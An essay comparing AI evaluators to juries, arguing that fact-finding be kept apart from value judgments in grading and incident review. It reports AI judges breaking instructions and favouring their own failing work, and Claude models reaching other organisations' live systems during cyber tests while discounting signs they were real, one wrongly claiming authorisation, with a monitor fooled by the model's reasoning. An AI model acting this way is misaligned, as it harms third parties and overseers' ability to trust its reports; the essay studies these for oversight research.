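AI systems also judge one another, mostly outside court. Developers use language models to compare answers, grade code and check the records of long tasks for signs of unsafe behavior, because there is too much material for people to read. The AI evaluator usually decides both what happened and whether it was acceptable.

An evaluator needs values to decide what is acceptable, and sometimes nobody has chosen them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about how to get to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other is short and recommends a single way. The rubric, or marking scheme, rewards all four qualities without ranking them, so it doesn't determine which answer is better. An evaluator that picks a winner without stating why some qualities matter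 more has made what Pan and colleagues call a "silent value completion".

Researchers gave six models the scores for 1,345 pairs of answers in which each answer beat the other on at least one criterion. The models worked without step-by-step reasoning, and their instructions told them not to name a winner in such cases. They named one anyway in 9 to 81 percent of the pairs, depending on the model. Whenever a model kept its choice after the researchers swapped the two answers, it had picked the one that won on more criteria, which the instructions expressly banned as a way of choosing.

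An evaluator that reports only facts has less room to add its own values. If it reports that a model deleted a file, anyone can check that against the log, but they can't use the log to check a verdict that the deletion was acceptable. Limiting the evaluator to facts matters most if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Confining an AI evaluator to findings of fact leaves less room for bias but does not eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models check answers against requirements that a computer could verify, such as whether code passed a test. On the programming tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing work as that of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate of the twelve, at 97 percent, so its errors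 were rare but strongly favored its own work. Most of the other models showed a much smaller bias or none.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for a purely descriptive AI, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause various harms. Whether the action went ahead would depend on people's tolerance for risk.

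The design comes from machine learning, not court procedure, though Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the ideal a "disinterested witness" in *The Scientist AI*. Before training, software would rewrite most text as a record that someone made a claim. The system would then estimate separately whether the claim is true. Many web pages that say the Earth is flat would teach it about the people who write them, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, contrasts this with ordinary language models, which first learn to predict the next words of a text.

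Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it would not reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions. A juror may shade the facts because she wants one side to win, and the hope is that a Scientist AI trained this way would have no such preference.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formula for the guardrail. Let *H* be a harmful event that people have defined. The guardrail withholds an answer if

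logit Pr(*H* if released) − logit Pr(*H* if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the probability of harm is 1 percent if the system stays silent and 2 percent if it answers. The difference is about 0.70, so the guardrail withholds the answer if α is 0.5 and releases it if α is 1. The estimates are the same either way. People set the thresholds, including a limit on the total risk that the system may add, and they also define *H*, which the paper calls a "normative decision".

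However, people would define *H* in ordinary language. If *H* is "someone suffers serious harm", the system must estimate what will happen and whether it would count as serious harm, which is a mixed question. Bengio and colleagues want the system to consider several interpretations, so that a dangerous one makes it more likely to withhold the answer. This is a sensible precaution, but the weight the system gives each interpretation is not an observation about the world.

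They also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system. The limit is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous systems, before training starts, at any level of training error. The second is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small because a disaster would require many coordinated false estimates that training does not reward. They argue from the design, without measurements from a finished system, and do not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

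Other researchers borrow from law more directly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that legal theory and AI alignment have the same structure and can help solve each other's problems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes institutions to check that AI systems respect the law, including through tests before release, monitoring afterwards and certification for high-risk uses. Both papers are mainly about the rules AI systems should follow and how to enforce them, but anyone enforcing those rules would need reliable findings about what the systems had done.

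A scoring sheet in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) comes closer to a fact-only evaluator. Evaluators using it must rely on observable evidence, "not inferred model intent". AI evaluators that used the sheet agreed closely with three psychologists on 100 sampled cases. But the sheet leaves out intent, which is the hardest question of fact and one that some judgments depend on.

### Was the model reckless?

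In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness, which it defined as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

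It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Its judgment of that model combines several questions.

| Question | Kind | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model do, and to which systems? | Fact, recorded in logs | An AI evaluator, with people checking samples |
| Did it take those systems to be simulated? | Fact, inferred | An AI evaluator gives evidence and a probability, and people decide whether to accept them |
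| What counts as reckless? | Law, or its equivalent here | People, before the evaluation |
| Was it reckless to continue? | Mixed | People |
| Should the developer retrain or restrict the model? | Consequence | People who must answer for the decision |

The logs show that Mythos 5 gained access to a security company's live database and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Anyone with the logs can check both findings, although deciding whether testing was systematic requires a little judgment.

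It is much harder to establish what the model believed was real. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted such statements. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and said it should not have relied only on what the model had written about its beliefs.

By then the model had better evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had described about 1 percent that way. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. With those signs, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent,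 but it went ahead about as often as it had without them. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped the original plan.

This is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognize the signs and discounted them. It does not establish what the model believed, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. An evaluator could avoid part of that dispute by answering a narrower question, such as whether the model would have continued if someone had told it plainly that the systems were real.

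Whether continuing was reckless depends on the standard. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so the finding about what Mythos 5 took to be real would almost decide the question. If the standard is what a careful agent would have checked, Mythos 5's failure to test its surroundings may be enough to make it reckless. An evaluator that reports only "reckless" doesn't show which standard it used. Anthropic called its ratings of how worrying each transcript was "subjective", which fairly describes answers to a mixed question.

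The choice of questions matters too. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it said yes 75 percent of the time, but when they then asked who had given that authorization, it always conceded that it had none. A form that asked only whether each model knew its target was real would make Opus 4.7 look worse than Mythos 5, whereas Anthropic took the opposite view.

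The developer also has an interest in how the mixed question is answered, since the answer reflects on its product. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate the incidents.

### Fixing the questions in advance

Some AI evaluations already resemble a special verdict. *Prosa* (2026), a test of models on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, has evaluators answer separate pass-or-fail questions, because a single overall score hides the reasoning behind it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of an evaluator setting its own priorities. The evaluator failed an AI system's contract review for overlooking a punctuation error, even though the review had correctly flagged a clause that imposed a three-year commitment. If people had decided beforehand which defects mattered most, the evaluator could not have ranked the punctuation error first.

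Narrow questions don't remove bias, though. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when evaluators saw one requirement at a time than when they saw all of them together. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to explain away a failure. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that borderline cases still raise a mixed question, because the evaluator must decide whether the case fits the criterion.

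People also cannot ask about problems they have not imagined. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. A fixed list of questions therefore needs a place for the evaluator to report unexpected facts, even though this gives it back some discretion.

### Hiding what an answer will trigger

Courts that hide the effect of a special verdict from jurors hope to give them less reason to slant their answers. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested a similar idea on AI evaluators. Three models classified the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, sometimes after being given a sentence about the consequences of their ratings.

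The largest effect came from a DeepSeek model judging subtly harmful answers. It called 33.1 percent of them unsafe when told nothing about the consequences, and 23.3 percent when told that high scores would lead to the rated model's release to millions of users. One would expect that warning to make an evaluator stricter. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

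Most of the other effects were smaller. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of 72 comparisons pointed towards leniency, but that count includes comparisons that showed no change, so it overstates the pattern. The result still favors hiding the consequences, since doing so has little downside. Jurors arguably deserve to know what punishment they are authorizing, but that argument doesn't apply to an AI evaluator that only reports facts.

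Like jurors in a car crash case, though, an AI evaluator may guess the consequences anyway. A capable model asked whether another model "took the systems to be real" will probably recognize an inquiry into blame, and it may slant its answer without showing this in its reasoning. Developers could ask the same question about many harmless transcripts and about staged incidents where they know the truth. This would help them measure the slant, though not prevent it. Courts cannot easily measure it in jurors.

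Consequence-invariant training is more ambitious because it tries to remove the evaluator's reason to slant its answer, even if the evaluator guesses the purpose. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", meaning from a system's answers alone.

### Keeping findings apart from their application

Pan and colleagues propose that ordinary software apply the rule after the evaluator has scored each criterion. The software names a winner only if every permitted way of weighing the criteria gives the same result. In the campus example, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if each of its two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of the second answer's has a weight of 0.15. If the weights are swapped, the second answer wins by the same margin. The software would therefore name no winner until someone openly decided how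 much brevity matters.

This procedure resembles the way a judge enters judgment on a special verdict, but its results are only as reliable as the findings it uses. Pan and colleagues tested this with human ratings. When they applied a fixed rule to each rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 28.8 percent when they used the average of other raters' scores instead. The scores for separate criteria evidently contained a good deal of personal judgment, which they would still contain if they were called findings of fact.

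An evaluator should also separate what a model did from what the model wrote about it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not. The monitor had concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. But the same monitor would probably have missed another incident if the model involved had not written about the harm it was causing. It would therefore be better to run the evaluator both with and without the reasoning, and report any difference, than to always exclude the reasoning.

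### Reviewing findings that anyone can re-run

Appeal courts generally defer less to lower courts as a question becomes more legal, and developers could partly adopt this approach. People might check samples of what an AI evaluator reports from logs, examine its inferences more closely, and decide for themselves whether conduct was reckless.

The usual case for deferring to findings of fact is much weaker when an AI evaluator makes them. Appeal courts defer partly because the trial judge watched the witnesses, but an evaluator and its reviewer can read the same transcript. Courts also defer because a new trial would be expensive, while running an evaluator again costs little. Reviewers should therefore routinely rerun the evaluator on important findings, including with the evidence in a different order, instead of asking only whether the first answer was plausible.

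Repetition is less reassuring than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this with the formula

effective number of judges = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. At the same correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only about 2.5. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten other AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

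Shared errors matter more when an evaluator reviews many cases. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had picked out from about 481 million. If one in a thousand of the reviewed transcripts contained an excuse that the evaluator always wrongly accepted, the evaluator would make about 9,200 mistakes, all in the same direction. A mistaken juror affects far fewer cases. But once someone discovers an evaluator's mistake, developers can correct it and run every case again.

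In court, the driver's lawyer would look hard for such a mistake in the cyclist's evidence. No one does this for an AI evaluator's findings unless someone arranges it. A developer could have a second model argue against each important finding. But that model may share the first one's errors, and Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges tend to favor the stronger advocate. It also helps to give outsiders the evidence, as Anthropic did when it released the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could test its analysis.

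### Whether models apply rules better than they find facts

There is a serious case for the opposite division, in which people find the facts and AI systems apply the rules. *OSReward* (2026) tested whether AI evaluators could tell if other models had completed computer tasks, which is a fairly plain question of fact. In two-thirds of their errors, the evaluators passed unfinished work. They relied far more on the other model's account of what it had done than on screenshots.

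Models appear to perform much better when someone else supplies the facts. GPT-5 chose the expected law in every run of Posner and Saran's crash case. In Pan and colleagues' tests, three models using step-by-step reasoning broke the rule against naming a winner only twice in 9,720 judgments.

But those three models only had to apply a complete rule to finished scores, which ordinary software can do without mistakes. The models did worse when they had to read the answers themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 presentations where human raters agreed that each answer was better in some respect, even though an explicit rule prohibited this. It also failed to state the value judgment behind its choice in 29.8 percent of 400 cases where the rubric left the trade-off open. The word "reckless" leaves a great deal open, so success with complete rules is weak evidence that a model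 should decide who was reckless.

Besides accuracy, accountability is also a reason for dividing the work. A model might predict perfectly how Anthropic's staff would apply their definition of recklessness, but the staff would still be accountable for the definition and for what they did about the result. They can delegate more of the fact-finding, and with 481 million transcripts they have little choice. AI evaluators still too often accept another model's account of itself, so developers should first test them on staged incidents where the truth is known.
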